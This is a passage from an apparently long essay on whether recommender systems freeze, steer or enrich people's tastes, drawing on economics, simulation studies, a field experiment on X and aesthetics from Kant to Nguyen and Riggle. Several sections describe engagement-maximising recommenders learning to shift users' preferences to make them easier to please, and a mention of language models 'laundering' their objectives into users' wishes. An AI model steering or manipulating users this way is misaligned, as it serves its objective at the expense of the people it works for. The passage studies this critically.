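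If this is right, the optimiser's task is much easier to state, because one set of preferences holds for a whole life. Nobody has to choose between serving the woman who loves Mitchell and serving the girl who couldn't stand her. The girl wanted the same thing but lacked the means to get it from those songs. Stigler and Becker note in a footnote that stable preferences, applied consistently, imply a discount rate of zero. That means a γ of 1, at which B wins easily.

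The theory's weakness is that it can fit almost any case. Smith's taste for Mitchell came without study or practice. A defender could reply that thirteen years of other music had built up the skill without her noticing, but could say the same about every change of taste. Stigler and Becker admitted that their thesis didn't allow direct proof and asked readers to judge it by how much it explained.

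Chapman and Gneezy (2024), in *Change Behavior, Motivation Will Follow(?)*, think that some tastes, but not all, are hidden preferences people already had. They too separate discovered tastes from acquired ones, but they count a taste as acquired only if the liking is really new, however long it takes to appear. Skiing takes a while to enjoy because beginners are mostly frightened, yet Chapman and Gneezy count it as a discovered taste because lessons give people the skill they need to find out they like it.

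They also warn that repeated behaviour may not involve liking at all. To test for liking, they imagine a magic button that delivers an activity's outcome without the activity. Someone who drinks coffee for the caffeine would press it, but someone who has come to love the taste would rather drink the coffee. A person who plays opera every evening to fit in with opera-loving friends hasn't acquired a taste for it, and neither has a person who leaves the same playlist running out of habit. In both cases a recommender's log would show plays increasing, much as it would for someone who had acquired the taste.

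Exploration like Google's suits discovered tastes well. For acquired tastes, Chapman and Gneezy leave open whether outside incentives can change the tastes of someone who doesn't want them changed. A system can put B in the queue, but the listener can always skip it, and acquiring the taste may take some effort on her part.

### Surprise as information

Even fixed tastes can take a long time to discover. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) models a consumer whose preferences never change but who has to estimate them from experience, the way a statistician fits a regression. She consumes bundles, such as playlists, and observes only how much she enjoyed each one as a whole.

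What a listener learns about her own taste depends on how somebody arranges her playlists. Suppose she hears two kinds of music, A and B, over ten evenings. If every playlist contains equal parts of each, she can't tell which of the two she is enjoying. If nine evenings are mixed and one is B alone, she can form a rough estimate of how much she likes B. If she hears A alone on five evenings and B alone on the other five, her estimate for B has a fifth of that variance.

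In this model, the listener revises her estimates only when a bundle turns out better or worse than she expected, and a provider who knew her mistakes could always prevent this. Suppose she overrates soul by 2 points and underrates jazz by 2. A playlist with equal amounts of both gives her, on average, the enjoyment she expected, so she corrects neither estimate. A provider who didn't know her mistakes could still slow her learning by bundling together the things she already hears most, or speed it up by breaking up the usual combinations.

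Della Lena and colleagues offer this to explain how dominant platforms can keep demand where it suits them. It supports the case for better optimisation in one respect, since it shows that a designer could supply useful surprise without knowing what the listener likes. But a provider could also use the same calculation to work out how to withhold surprise.

### When behaviour is a poor guide to enjoyment

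So far the optimiser has been able to see how many points each song gives, but real platforms see plays and skips instead. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a model to show how badly a platform can go wrong when it treats plays and skips as a measure of those points, even if its only aim is to make its users happy.

Their user has two selves. One is thoughtful and has some idea of how long a visit is worth. The other is impulsive and grabs the next item whenever the last one appealed to it, like a guest with a bowl of crisps. A session therefore has two parts: the part that the thoughtful self wants, and a tail in which she has had enough but keeps watching. On average:

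Session length = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

Net value = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

The average value of an item is v, and the value of spending the same time elsewhere is W. After each item, the thoughtful self still wants more with probability q, and the impulsive self takes over with probability p. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the moreishness of the content. The figures below are invented and use v = 2 and W = 1.

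| Content | q | p | Session length | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Of more lasting interest | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.909 | 20 | 0 |

Both changes double the length of the session, so the platform can't use session length to tell which one doubles what the user gets out of it and which leaves her with nothing. If the content became slightly more moreish still, the thoughtful self would stop opening the app, and engagement would drop to zero after climbing steadily. A longer planning horizon wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because total engagement over more sessions still doesn't measure what the user gets out of them.

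The model doesn't cover changes of taste. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the content stays the same on average and that past viewing doesn't alter later enjoyment. In their model, the impulsive self can only prolong a session. A person trying to get to like opera has the opposite problem, because her thoughtful self wants to go on and her impulsive self wants to skip. If a platform treats the skip as her considered opinion, it makes the same mistake in the other direction. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that even small amounts of other data could help a platform learn what kind of content it is serving, and asking people whether they were glad they had stayed would be an obvious source.

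### Incentives, delay and missing data

In practice, the company chooses the reward that the optimiser adds up. Chen and colleagues took occasional visitors becoming regular ones as a sign of a better long-term experience. It may well be one, but the sleep campaign would look like a success on much the same measure, because it increased use when it was meant to reduce it. A company doesn't lose subscribers for failing to help them acquire new tastes, and it may even save money by steering them towards tastes that are easy to satisfy.

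Delay would be a problem even for a well-intentioned company. Zhu and Van Roy observe that recommenders mostly ignore what users do after their immediate response, and that probing for delayed feedback is especially hard when rewards are rare. To address this, they developed deep exploration, which treats recommendation as a sequence of decisions, and it performed much better than existing algorithms in realistic simulators. However, a simulated user can come to love opera only if somebody has programmed that possibility, and programming it well requires knowing how often it happens to real people.

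Thirteen years passed between Smith's first hearing of Mitchell and the afternoon at Tintern Abbey. A system that discounted the future by only 0.1 per cent per day would give that afternoon less than 1 per cent of the weight of the evening she first heard the songs. It would also have to work out which of the thousands of things she had heard in between had led to her change of taste.

The optimiser could avoid the delay by learning from other people. If many listeners with similar histories had come to love B by their tenth hearing, the system could predict the same for a newcomer and play B to her with some confidence. But those listeners must have heard B ten times through some other source, such as friends, radio or an earlier round of exploration. For a style that hardly anyone has stuck with, or one that musicians have only just invented, the system has no such records and can rely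 only on a bonus for playing untried music. Where records exist, they come mostly from people who chose to keep listening, and those people may already have been the most likely to come to love the style.

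## The case that optimised media steer tastes rather than freeze them

An optimiser that looks far enough ahead will play style B to a listener who doesn't like it yet, because it predicts that her taste will change and that the change will raise the total it is maximising. That total may not measure anything she cares about. People who worry about steering accept that optimised media can change tastes, but they fear that tastes will move in whatever direction suits the platform.

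### Making a viewer easier to please

Some tastes bring a platform more engagement than others. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) give two reasons in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. A catalogue may hold more for people with one taste than for people with another, and people who strongly like one kind of content may engage more than people with milder tastes. A system that maximises engagement over many sessions can therefore raise its score by causing a preference shift, a change in what a user likes that results from what the system showed them.

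In this invented example, a viewer watches one programme every evening, and the platform scores a point if she finishes it. She finishes 60 per cent of the documentaries the platform picks, because her interests are particular and it often guesses wrong. She finishes 40 per cent of reality-show episodes at first, but each evening of them raises that rate by 5 percentage points, up to 90 per cent, as she gets to know the casts. The last column values every reality-show episode at 0.4 points, based on her taste on the first evening.

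| Evenings | Documentaries, points | Reality shows, points | Reality shows by her first taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 12.0 | 15.25 | 8.0 |
| 50 | 30.0 | 42.25 | 20.0 |

A system that looks ahead fewer than nine evenings will stay with documentaries, but one that looks ahead fifty will switch to reality shows and score about 42 points instead of 30. Judged by her original taste, the switch would score 20 points instead of 30.

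This curve is the same as style B's, and an optimiser would make both switches for the same reason. But these points measure whether she finishes an episode, not how much she enjoys it, as B's did. She may finish more episodes because she has come to love them or because each one ends on a cliffhanger, and the platform gets the same points in both cases.

So optimising over a long horizon, which Knight recommends as a cure for narrowness, also rewards steering users' tastes. This can happen without anyone intending it, because engineers set engagement as the goal and training favours whatever sequence of programmes produces more of it. Some researchers have therefore proposed keeping recommenders short-sighted, but Carroll and colleagues point out that short-sighted systems can also influence users in bad ways.

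### Simulating the shift before it happens

Carroll and colleagues wanted companies to be able to check a recommender for such effects before releasing it. They represent a user's taste and each item as lists of numbers, and calculate engagement by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. At each step the system shows a few items and the user picks one, usually one she likes, after which her taste may change.

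The rule for that change comes from an economic theory of chosen preferences. Users drift towards tastes they expect to be convenient. Someone who expects to see mostly reality shows will have a better time if she likes them, and she weighs that against how much she would enjoy them with her current tastes.

A real company sees only what it showed and what people picked, so Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network on such records, using 7,500 simulated histories of ten steps each. The network estimates a user's current taste from her history. They used an assumed rule to turn that estimate into a predicted pick, and trained the network by comparing the prediction with the actual pick. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, they had the recommender choose some items, used the network to simulate the user's pick, added that pick to her history and repeated the process. The network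 recovered the simulated users' tastes almost as well as a calculation that used the true rules.

To judge a shift, they also named two "safe" paths for a user's taste, without trying to define a bad shift, and measured how far a recommender took her from them. On one path, her taste stays as it was at the start. On the other, it changes as it would if she saw random recommendations, a rough substitute for a person who could look through the whole catalogue. They used the tastes she would have had on each path to score the items she picked under the real recommender. The penalised systems in the table add those scores to their goal.

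| Recommender | By current taste | By initial taste | By taste under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system got the most engagement by moving users to tastes that made their choices more predictable. The items it led them to pick had slightly negative value when judged by their original tastes. The penalty reduced the system's engagement by about 30 per cent and kept users much closer to both safe paths. The penalty also worked when the system trained only on the network's simulation of users, as a real company's system might have to.

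But these users were simulated, and Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation to reward steering. They made users' choices less random in certain regions of taste, and the long-horizon system learned to steer users towards them. The experiment shows that a system can learn to exploit such an incentive and that a penalty can restrain it. It can't show how often such incentives exist on real platforms, and in 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence occurs in practice.

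The penalty can also block acquired tastes. Suppose the listener has come to like B, which now gives her 9 points against 6 for A. By her initial taste, B is worth only 2. If the catalogue holds just these two styles, she would also have come to like B under random recommendations, so B scores 9 + 2 + 9 = 20 and A scores 6 + 6 + 6 = 18. With a hundred styles, random recommendations would have given her B about twice in 200 hearings, and by the taste she would then have had, B would be worth only about 4. B's total falls to 15 against 18 for A, so a penalised system would keep recommending A. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will flag some harmless changes, and they don't want a system that holds people's preferences still.

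### Steering without looking ahead

A recommender can move tastes even if it makes no plans and assumes that tastes never change. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analysed a bandit, an algorithm that learns by trying options and recording the responses. In their model each recommendation pulls the user's taste a little way towards the recommended item:

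New taste = old taste + β × (item − old taste)

The pull, β, weakens over time, since early experiences tend to affect people's preferences most. The algorithm recommends each item with a probability proportional to exp(a × predicted liking). If a is 0, every item is equally likely. The larger a is, the more the algorithm favours items with high predicted liking.

Their example has three items, which could stand for soul at (1, 0), jazz at (0, 1) and a blend of the two at (0.71, 0.71). One user leans towards soul, one leans towards jazz and one likes both. When *a* is 7, all three users end up with the same taste, but when *a* is 8, their final tastes differ depending on where they started.

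A small change in a can have a large effect on what a user is eventually recommended. Once the algorithm has learned that a user's taste is (0.7, 0.2), raising a from 7 to 8 increases the chance that it recommends soul next from about 60 to 62 per cent. But each recommendation moves her taste, which affects the next recommendation. Solving the model's equations for its resting points shows that with a at 7, everyone ends up getting the blend about 77 per cent of the time. With a at 8, a user can instead end up getting soul about 80 per cent of the time.

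More exploitation therefore splits users up, which is what Lankireddy and colleagues mean by polarisation. Exploration also changes tastes. When a is 0, everyone drifts to the average of the catalogue, whatever they liked at first, so whoever assembles the catalogue decides where they end up. This complicates Carroll and colleagues' second safe path, because random recommendations also push tastes in a particular direction.

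The algorithm also ends up with an accurate estimate of the user's taste, despite its false assumption that tastes are fixed. It is accurate because the user's taste has settled, whereas Knight's curator was accurate because it never gave unfamiliar styles a chance to improve. When many people share the system, its heaviest users also influence everyone else's tastes through it.

All of this depends on the model's assumptions that every recommendation attracts the user in the long run, even one they dislike, and that nobody gets bored. Under these assumptions, Zadie Smith's taste would have moved a little towards Joni Mitchell at the first hearing. A later section covers the psychological question of how far exposure breeds liking. Lankireddy and colleagues mention a different model, by Dean and Morgenstern, in which people agree more with recommendations that fit their views and reject the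 others. Neither group tested its assumptions on people.

### A long chain of small steps

In *Youtube self-radicalization as a bespoke transformative experience* (2017), the philosopher Mark Alfano describes how such a drift might feel to the person it happens to. He starts from Laurie Paul's work on transformative experiences, which teach a person something she couldn't have known beforehand and change what she values. The usual examples are dramatic, such as going to war or having a child, but Alfano thinks the change can also happen slowly. For example, a person who used to despise football moves to a new town and gradually finds herself supporting its team.

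He suggests that a string of YouTube recommendations can do the same, taking a viewer "from incredulity to interest to fascination to zealotry". The system tailors the string to the viewer, picking each video using her own history and the histories of people who watched similar things. She may never face a choice that looks important, because each time she only decides whether to watch one more video, slightly different from the last.

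Alfano's claim was conditional, and later evidence on YouTube is mixed. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2020 paper by Alfano and others which found that systems of this kind recommend extremist content to keep people engaged. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of Google's search engine and YouTube that found little evidence of filter bubbles. Both findings are mainly about what the systems show viewers, who can watch a lot of something without coming to value it.

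If Alfano is right about small steps, a limit on each step won't be enough. A system allowed to move someone's taste by one point a day could move it by 365 points in a year. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) therefore proposes limiting both the size of any single shift and the total over a period. It measures a shift as the distance between the preferences expected under the system and those expected under a baseline, which in some settings would be minimal intervention. Like Carroll and colleagues' penalty, these limits apply whether or not the person is glad of the change.

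The worry also extends to language models that learn what an individual user likes. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours that kind of learning but warns of "preference laundering", in which a system's own objectives gradually become the user's wishes. The system would then appear to serve wishes it had helped to produce.

### Users who push back

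In most of these models, users accept whatever is recommended, but real people sometimes notice that a feed is influencing them. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) modelled a user who clicks less often whenever her opinion has drifted too far from where it began. The opinion is a number between −1 and 1, which could represent a political view or a preference among film genres. If the recommendations and her friends keep pulling her opinion away from its starting point, she eventually stops clicking.

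Suppose a user and her friends all start at 0 and the platform keeps recommending content at 1. After each click, her new position is 40 per cent her starting point, 20 per cent her friends' average and 40 per cent the recommendation. If everybody clicks on everything, they all settle at 0.5. If she stops clicking and her friends carry on, she settles at about 0.17 rather than 0, because her friends still pass on some of the platform's influence.

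Resisting also means giving up whatever she enjoyed about the content, so it is worthwhile only if she cares enough about staying as she was. In the model, any movement away from her starting point is a loss. This assumption fits someone protecting a political conviction better than someone who hopes to acquire new tastes.

Platforms have started to offer a less drastic way to resist. Trattner (2026), in *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*, describes controls that Meta announced for Facebook on 13 October 2026, which let people say in their own words what they want to see. Meta combines these instructions with its existing signals. Trattner, who studies news recommenders, asks what happens when an instruction conflicts with what the user does afterwards. The viewer in the first table might ask for documentaries on Monday and finish a reality show on Tuesday. If the system gives more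 weight to what she watched than to what she asked for, her request will have little effect.

### What experiments on live platforms have found

The best recent field evidence of a lasting shift is about politics. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks. They worked without the company's cooperation and paid participants to stay on their assigned feed.

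Among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, the algorithm changed some opinions. Those who switched to it were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. They were also more likely to follow conservative accounts (11.7 per cent against 8.0). The algorithm did not change the feed very much. It increased the share of right-leaning posts by 2.9 percentage points, according to Timothy Graham of QUT's School of Communication.

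Switching off the algorithmic feed had no significant effect on the political opinions of the 3,759 people who had already been using it. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that first exposure has lasting effects, partly because people keep following the accounts they found through the algorithm. That inference is reasonable, but the results for switching the algorithm on and off come from different people, and nobody in the experiment had it switched on and then off again. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also have been easier to influence than those who hadn't.

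Party allegiance didn't change in either group. The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, suggests that opinions on current issues may shift faster than deeper political identities, which might take much longer than a few weeks to change. Similarly, a liking for this month's single may change as easily as an opinion on a news story, while a love of opera may be more like a party allegiance.

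The sleep-reminder campaign in China, which left the boosted group with more games in its feeds for weeks, is closer to entertainment. Luo and colleagues also found that the boosted group watched a larger fraction of what the system recommended in almost every category. The viewing figures alone can't show whether the feed had become better at matching existing tastes or the tastes themselves had changed. Luo and colleagues favour the first explanation, and their other evidence supports it.

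A better test would measure people's choices outside their feeds. *Constructive Alignment* suggests comparing the choices people make in one fixed situation when researchers can't observe their preferences directly. Researchers could offer both groups the same menu of films or songs a few months later, with no recommender to order it. If the boosted group still chose more of what had been boosted, its members' tastes would probably have changed. Neither the X experiment nor the sleep campaign included such a test, so the claim that recommenders steer artistic taste still rests on simulations and analogy with politics.

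### Friends, teachers and critics

People have always shaped each other's tastes, and it isn't obvious why a recommender's influence should be worse. Alfano's own examples of slow transformation include losing a friend and going to college. Smith's husband kept playing Mitchell after she had begged him to stop, which is more forceful than anything a streaming service does. If changing someone's taste were wrong in itself, he would have wronged her, and good music teachers would wrong their students.

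The objection to steering must be narrower, and the obvious candidate is the platform's incentive. Her husband gained nothing by making her easier to please. A teacher who takes a class through a difficult symphony usually leaves the pupils harder to please, and a critic gives reasons that readers can argue with. The long-horizon system in Carroll and colleagues' simulation gained from each user it made more predictable, and it gave no reasons. A platform can also steer hundreds of millions of people under the same incentive, whereas one person's friends and teachers tend to steer them in different directions.

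This contrast is easy to exaggerate. Record companies and commercial radio stations also made money from tastes that were cheap to satisfy, long before recommendation feeds existed. Friends who all use the same service are also a weaker safeguard than they seem, as Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's model shows.

Franklin and colleagues argue that researchers can't sort out such cases without a better understanding of how preferences change, and call for a new field, Preference Science, that would bring together psychology, economics, computer science, philosophy and law. They start from the finding that behaviour often comes before liking, so a system that changes what people do may later change what they want. They distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation, though where to draw the lines depends on who should judge.

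They also point out that people have preferences about how their preferences form. Smith might be happy that a stubborn husband led her to love Mitchell, but object if a company had done so after calculating what the change was worth. She would enjoy the songs equally either way, so a system that measured only her enjoyment would not detect her objection.

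## The case that finding one's own way to art has a value of its own

Some philosophers think that part of the value of art comes from working out one's own opinion of it. In their view, this value can be missing even when a recommendation delights the listener and nobody is trying to steer her, and a record of how much she enjoyed the song doesn't measure it.

### Liking a thing and finding it beautiful

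The argument goes back to Immanuel Kant's *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), which separates the agreeable from the beautiful. Someone who calls a wine agreeable is saying only that she likes it and accepts that others may not, while someone who calls a poem beautiful is claiming that others ought to like it too. In *An Essay on Beauty and Judgment*, the philosopher Alexander Nehamas explains that this claim is hard to back up because it rests on a feeling, and no rule connects the features of a work with that feeling. For example, obsessive social detail gives Proust's great novel its power, but Nehamas finds the same kind of detail boring in the diaries of the Goncourt brothers.

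Kant also held that people have to judge for themselves. Martínez Marín (2024), in *Varieties of Aesthetic Autonomy*, quotes his statement that "Taste makes claim merely to autonomy". Someone who adopts other people's verdicts lets those people govern her taste, even if the verdicts are right.

Streaming companies mostly aim at the agreeable. The Netflix executive Bela Bajaria called quality subjective and said she just wanted to "super-serve the audience". MediaCommons quotes her remark as a sign that personal taste matters more at Netflix than aesthetic value. A podcast episode, *What are recommendation algorithms doing to our sense of taste?*, goes further and argues that recommenders can serve only the agreeable, because they deal only in likes and dislikes.

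A recommendation system could be very good at finding songs a listener would call beautiful without any information about why she finds them beautiful. She will usually replay a song she thinks is beautiful, as she will one she merely likes, and the system can learn from those replays. Kant's claim that no feature guarantees beauty doesn't rule this out, because the system only needs to predict one person's response. But when she calls a song beautiful, she is making a claim about the song rather than predicting her own response, and she is the one who would have to defend that claim to a friend who disagreed.

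### Beauty as a promise

Nehamas thinks that Kant was wrong to demand everyone's agreement about beauty. He also thinks that people judge a work beautiful well before they finish studying it, rather than afterwards, as most people suppose. For Nehamas, the judgement is a guess that there is more to find in the work, and that life would be better with the work in it. He borrows a phrase from the novelist Stendhal and calls beauty a promise of happiness.

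A promise can fail, and nobody can check this one in advance, because the listener doesn't yet know what the work will give her. Nehamas thinks that if she knew it completely, it would no longer attract her. She also can't foresee how it will affect her, because loving one work leads to other works and to the people who care about them. She may become someone she would not have wanted to be, and by then she may no longer see anything wrong with that.

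His own example is mild. He used to think television was vulgar, commercial and boring, but he later came to regard the police series *Homicide* as a worthy competitor to the novelist Ian McEwan. He asks whether he should judge that change by his old standards or his new ones. Laurie Paul's work on transformative experience and Agnes Callard's on aspiration also deal with this difficulty.

In *Beauty Revisited* (2025), an interview in Khōrein, Nehamas describes a long attachment to *Olympia*, Manet's painting of a naked woman on a bed who stares back at the viewer. He had come to think he could get nothing more out of it. Then he saw it again and noticed that she is holding the edge of a silk coverlet. The painting came alive for him again, and he still doesn't know whether she is about to cover herself or has just uncovered herself.

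Such attachments can also go badly. In *Only a Promise of Happiness*, a review of Nehamas's 2007 book of the same name, Donougho notes that Nehamas has to admit that they can lead to disappointment and even self-delusion. The book mentions Proust's character Swann, who wasted years on a woman who wasn't his type.

Even a perfect forecast of whether a listener will enjoy a song would leave most of the risk that Nehamas describes. Suppose a service's forecasts are right 99 times in 100. A listener who follows them is unlikely to sit through a dull four minutes, but that isn't the risk that worries Nehamas. The service can't predict what she will hear in the song the fiftieth time, or how ten years of caring about such music will change her.

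The service could do more harm by making it easy to enjoy each song and move on to the next. Nehamas says in the interview that the true opposite of beauty is the nondescript, which people don't notice at all, rather than the ugly. Smith hated Mitchell, but she did notice her. She would have enjoyed a queue of pleasant songs much more, but if she never thought about them again, they would have offered her less on Nehamas's view.

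Whether the risk is worth having for its own sake is less clear. Someone who could have Nehamas's years with *Olympia* without the risk of ending up like Swann would presumably choose to. Nehamas himself weighs effort against likely benefit when he decides which works to return to. He gave up on Thomas Mann's *The Magic Mountain* after several readings because he expected too little from another one to justify the effort. A good recommender might have helped him make this ordinary prediction.

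### Why not ask an expert?

C. Thi Nguyen, in *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement*, starts from a puzzle about experts. He takes whatever pills his doctor prescribes. But if a jazz expert told him that Thelonious Monk's solo version of "Smoke Gets in Your Eyes" was brilliantly complex, it would seem wrong for him to adopt that opinion on the expert's word alone. His argument runs roughly like this:

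1. People who appreciate art try to get it right. They watch films again, check details and argue about reasons.
2. If the point were to have correct opinions, they should defer to experts, who are correct more often.
3. They refuse to defer, and they think something is wrong with people who do.
4. In some activities the goal isn't the point. Nguyen climbs rocks to clear his head. He has to try to reach the top, but it doesn't matter whether he gets there.
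5. The best explanation of the first three steps is that appreciating art is an activity of this kind. A correct opinion is the goal, and the looking, comparing and reconsidering are the point.
6. So a person who takes over an expert's opinion defeats the point, like a marathon runner who takes a taxi to the finish line.

Nguyen calls this looking and reconsidering "engagement", but "active appreciation" is a safer name because he means something very different from clicks and watch time. He thinks the goal of being right still matters, because people without it would have no reason to look closely and could stop thinking about a film as soon as it pleased them.

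The fifth step is the easiest to resist, because there are other explanations. Some philosophers hold that aesthetic judgements only express feelings, in which case experts have no special truths to pass on. Alison Hills, as Martínez Marín describes her view, thinks that people need to understand why a work is good and generally can't get that understanding from testimony alone. On her account the result, understanding the work, does matter, and a critic or recommender that explained a work well could bring a listener closer to it.

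Nguyen has a partial reply. He loves the Chinese poet Tu Fu because he always finds more in the poems, and he points out that people call a work shallow if they understand it too quickly. If they only wanted correct opinions, they ought to welcome a work that was easy to understand. This counts against the view that correct opinions are the goal, but less against Hills, since a deep work may simply contain more to understand.

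### Two museum-goers and a worse dinner

Nguyen tests the argument on two invented people. Brandon goes round every museum with an audio tour. He looks only at the paintings and details it describes, and accepts each verdict once he can see those details for himself. He lives his whole aesthetic life this way. Kate watches many films and thinks hard about all of them, but she sometimes condemns a film she hasn't seen because she knows the studio's earlier work.

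Unlike Kate, Brandon follows the rule that people should judge only what they have experienced first-hand, and his opinions are probably more reliable than hers. But Nguyen thinks Brandon has a much poorer life with art than Kate does, because Brandon never decides where to look.

Nguyen also describes a change in his own taste. He used to live happily on fast food and frozen dinners, until he travelled with a friend who knew about food. When he got home to his small town, burgers and fish sticks no longer appealed to him, and he couldn't buy much else there.

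Suppose, to invent some figures, that he enjoyed nine dinners in ten before the trip and three in ten afterwards. A system that counted enjoyable dinners would record the trip as a disaster. Nguyen thinks his life improved in important ways, because he had learned to tell the dinners apart. If he is right, a change of taste can make a life better while lowering its total enjoyment, and even an optimiser that planned over a whole lifetime would be maximising the wrong quantity. Someone who no longer enjoyed fish sticks and had nothing better to eat might reasonably disagree.

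Nguyen is happy to let experts suggest films and restaurants, because they know which ones will reward long attention. He objects only to letting them supply the verdict too. For example, he imagines playing *Culture*, an album by the rap group Migos, a handful of times and finding it dull. A friend with a good ear then tells him that it uses rhythm in a revolutionary way and that he has missed its groove. He shouldn't simply agree, but he now has a reason to play it again.

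The friend has got him to hear the album again and given him something to listen for. A recommender that tracked his responses would probably have dropped the album by then. One with a long planning horizon would keep playing it, but normally without any hint about what to listen for.

### Riggle's objection

Nick Riggle, in *Autonomy and Aesthetic Valuing*, agrees that people should form their own opinions of art but thinks that Nguyen gives the wrong reason for it. Nguyen says that borrowed opinions cut active appreciation short. If active appreciation is what counts, though, there is a good case for believing what other people say, because their opinions often get it started. A person who accepts a friend's word that an album is wonderful will want to hear it, and will probably listen more carefully and have more to talk about afterwards.

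Riggle also thinks that opinions about art are worth having, not just worth forming. If a devoted fan of A Tribe Called Quest woke up one day no longer believing that the group is excellent, she would be troubled, perhaps deeply, because the belief is part of who she is. Nguyen treats such beliefs more like goals, which matter only because pursuing them gets people to engage with art.

Riggle's third complaint concerns the case of Brandon. Audio tours are often very good, and Brandon probably gets plenty of active appreciation from his. On Nguyen's theory, the only problem is that he could be getting more, which is true of nearly everybody. Yet Nguyen and Riggle both feel that something more serious has gone wrong.

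Riggle instead describes caring about art as a social practice in which people exercise two abilities. The first, discretionary valuing, is the ability to choose what to value, and how, when nothing compels the choice. The second, volitional openness, is the ability to set aside everyday aims and respond to whatever is there. People develop both by sharing work, arguing about it and imitating each other, and Riggle takes this mutual support to be the highest good in aesthetic life. Brandon's trouble is that he has stopped choosing and can respond only to the parts of a painting that the tour picks out.

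The argument in Smith's car is a good example of Riggle's point, although she hated the song at the time. Her husband learned something about a song he already loved from her bad-tempered remark about "Jingle Bells", and she got the chance to love it too because he was stubborn. Cross (2024), in *Social Aesthetic Goods and Aesthetic Alienation*, similarly argues that many of the richest goods in aesthetic life depend on people doing things together.

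Riggle therefore sees a recommendation as an invitation. He thinks audio guides can improve people's lives with art, as critics, teachers and friends can, as long as people don't treat the invitations as requirements and also make some of their own. He is warier of digital platforms, which automate people's choices and have a commercial reason to keep them watching. His theory also gives a reason to care whether other people are hearing the same music, since two friends with perfectly personalised queues might each love every song but have none in common to argue about.

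Riggle may give the social side of art too much importance. Someone who listens to her records alone and tells nobody about them doesn't seem to be missing the main value of music, even if she would enjoy company. Riggle also concludes that the rule to judge from first-hand experience and the rule to judge for oneself are the same, because both require people to use their own aesthetic abilities. Martínez Marín disagrees, because a person can hear a song and judge it without ever asking what makes it good. She adds another kind of independence, which a person has when she recognises a liking as an expression of who she is.

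A listener who lets a service choose everything still hears each song for herself. The service doesn't usually help her understand why a song works, but it doesn't stop her from finding out. What she comes to like may mean little to her, however, if she never thinks about it. Friends, mentors and experts always help to form taste, so Martínez Marín doesn't conclude that it should be free of influence.

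### Recommenders that aim to captivate

Anthony Cross applies these ideas to streaming in a 2026 paper in the *Journal of Aesthetics and Art Criticism*. He accepts that people need help choosing, since nobody can look through everything on Spotify or Netflix. But he argues that relying too heavily on recommenders can reduce people's autonomy, how much they explore and, in the end, the satisfaction they get from art.

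He mostly blames the goal of captivating users. A system with that goal favours works that are attractive at first and take no effort, and equally effortless ways of taking them in. Over time, he argues, this reshapes people's aesthetic personalities and anchors them to the platform.

Cross's argument combines a worry about steering with one about autonomy, and the two need different kinds of support. Whether people who use recommenders explore less, or enjoy art less, has to be measured. The claim about autonomy doesn't depend on those measurements in the same way, because a listener could explore a huge range of music and enjoy all of it while, like Brandon, never choosing for herself.

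Cross's criticism applies only to overreliance on recommenders, and largely to those that aim to captivate, which he describes as the most popular kind. Much of it might not apply to a recommender with another goal, and Cross goes on to ask whether people could use recommenders in ways that are better for them.

### The feed as a mirror

Brown shares some of this worry. He relies on Harry Frankfurt's idea of a second-order desire, a desire about one's own desires. A smoker who wishes he didn't want cigarettes has one, as did Smith when she wished she could get into Talking Heads. Brown argues that recommenders frustrate such desires because they learn from behaviour, which is a poor guide to them.

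He cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song in which people could set limits on their phone use that they couldn't easily override. About 78 per cent set limits and kept them into the final weeks without being paid to, and the experiment cut screen time by 22 minutes a day. Many people, then, use their phones more than they would like, but the experiment doesn't show that they wanted to spend those minutes on harder music.

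But Brown also thinks that recommendations can help people understand themselves. The BBC journalist Ellie House came to realise that she was bisexual after noticing that Netflix kept offering her series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters, and that Spotify had suggested a playlist it described as "sapphic". Brown stresses that House didn't defer to an algorithm. The recommendations prompted her to consider her sexuality, and she reached the conclusion herself. When Nguyen's friend praises *Culture*, he similarly gives Nguyen a reason to reconsider but lets him judge for himself.

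The book chapter *If You Liked That, You Will Love This* compares systems that give people more of what they already love to the pool in which Narcissus admired his reflection, and warns that a mind that never meets anything new stagnates. House's case partly answers this warning, because she saw something in her reflection that she hadn't known was there.

Recommendations can also mislead people about themselves. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed fills with posts for conservative women. She decides that she must be behaving like a conservative and sees less of her family as a result. But the posts may only reflect which part of London she lives in. Brown therefore wants recommenders to show users the reasons for their suggestions, and in particular what "users like you" means.

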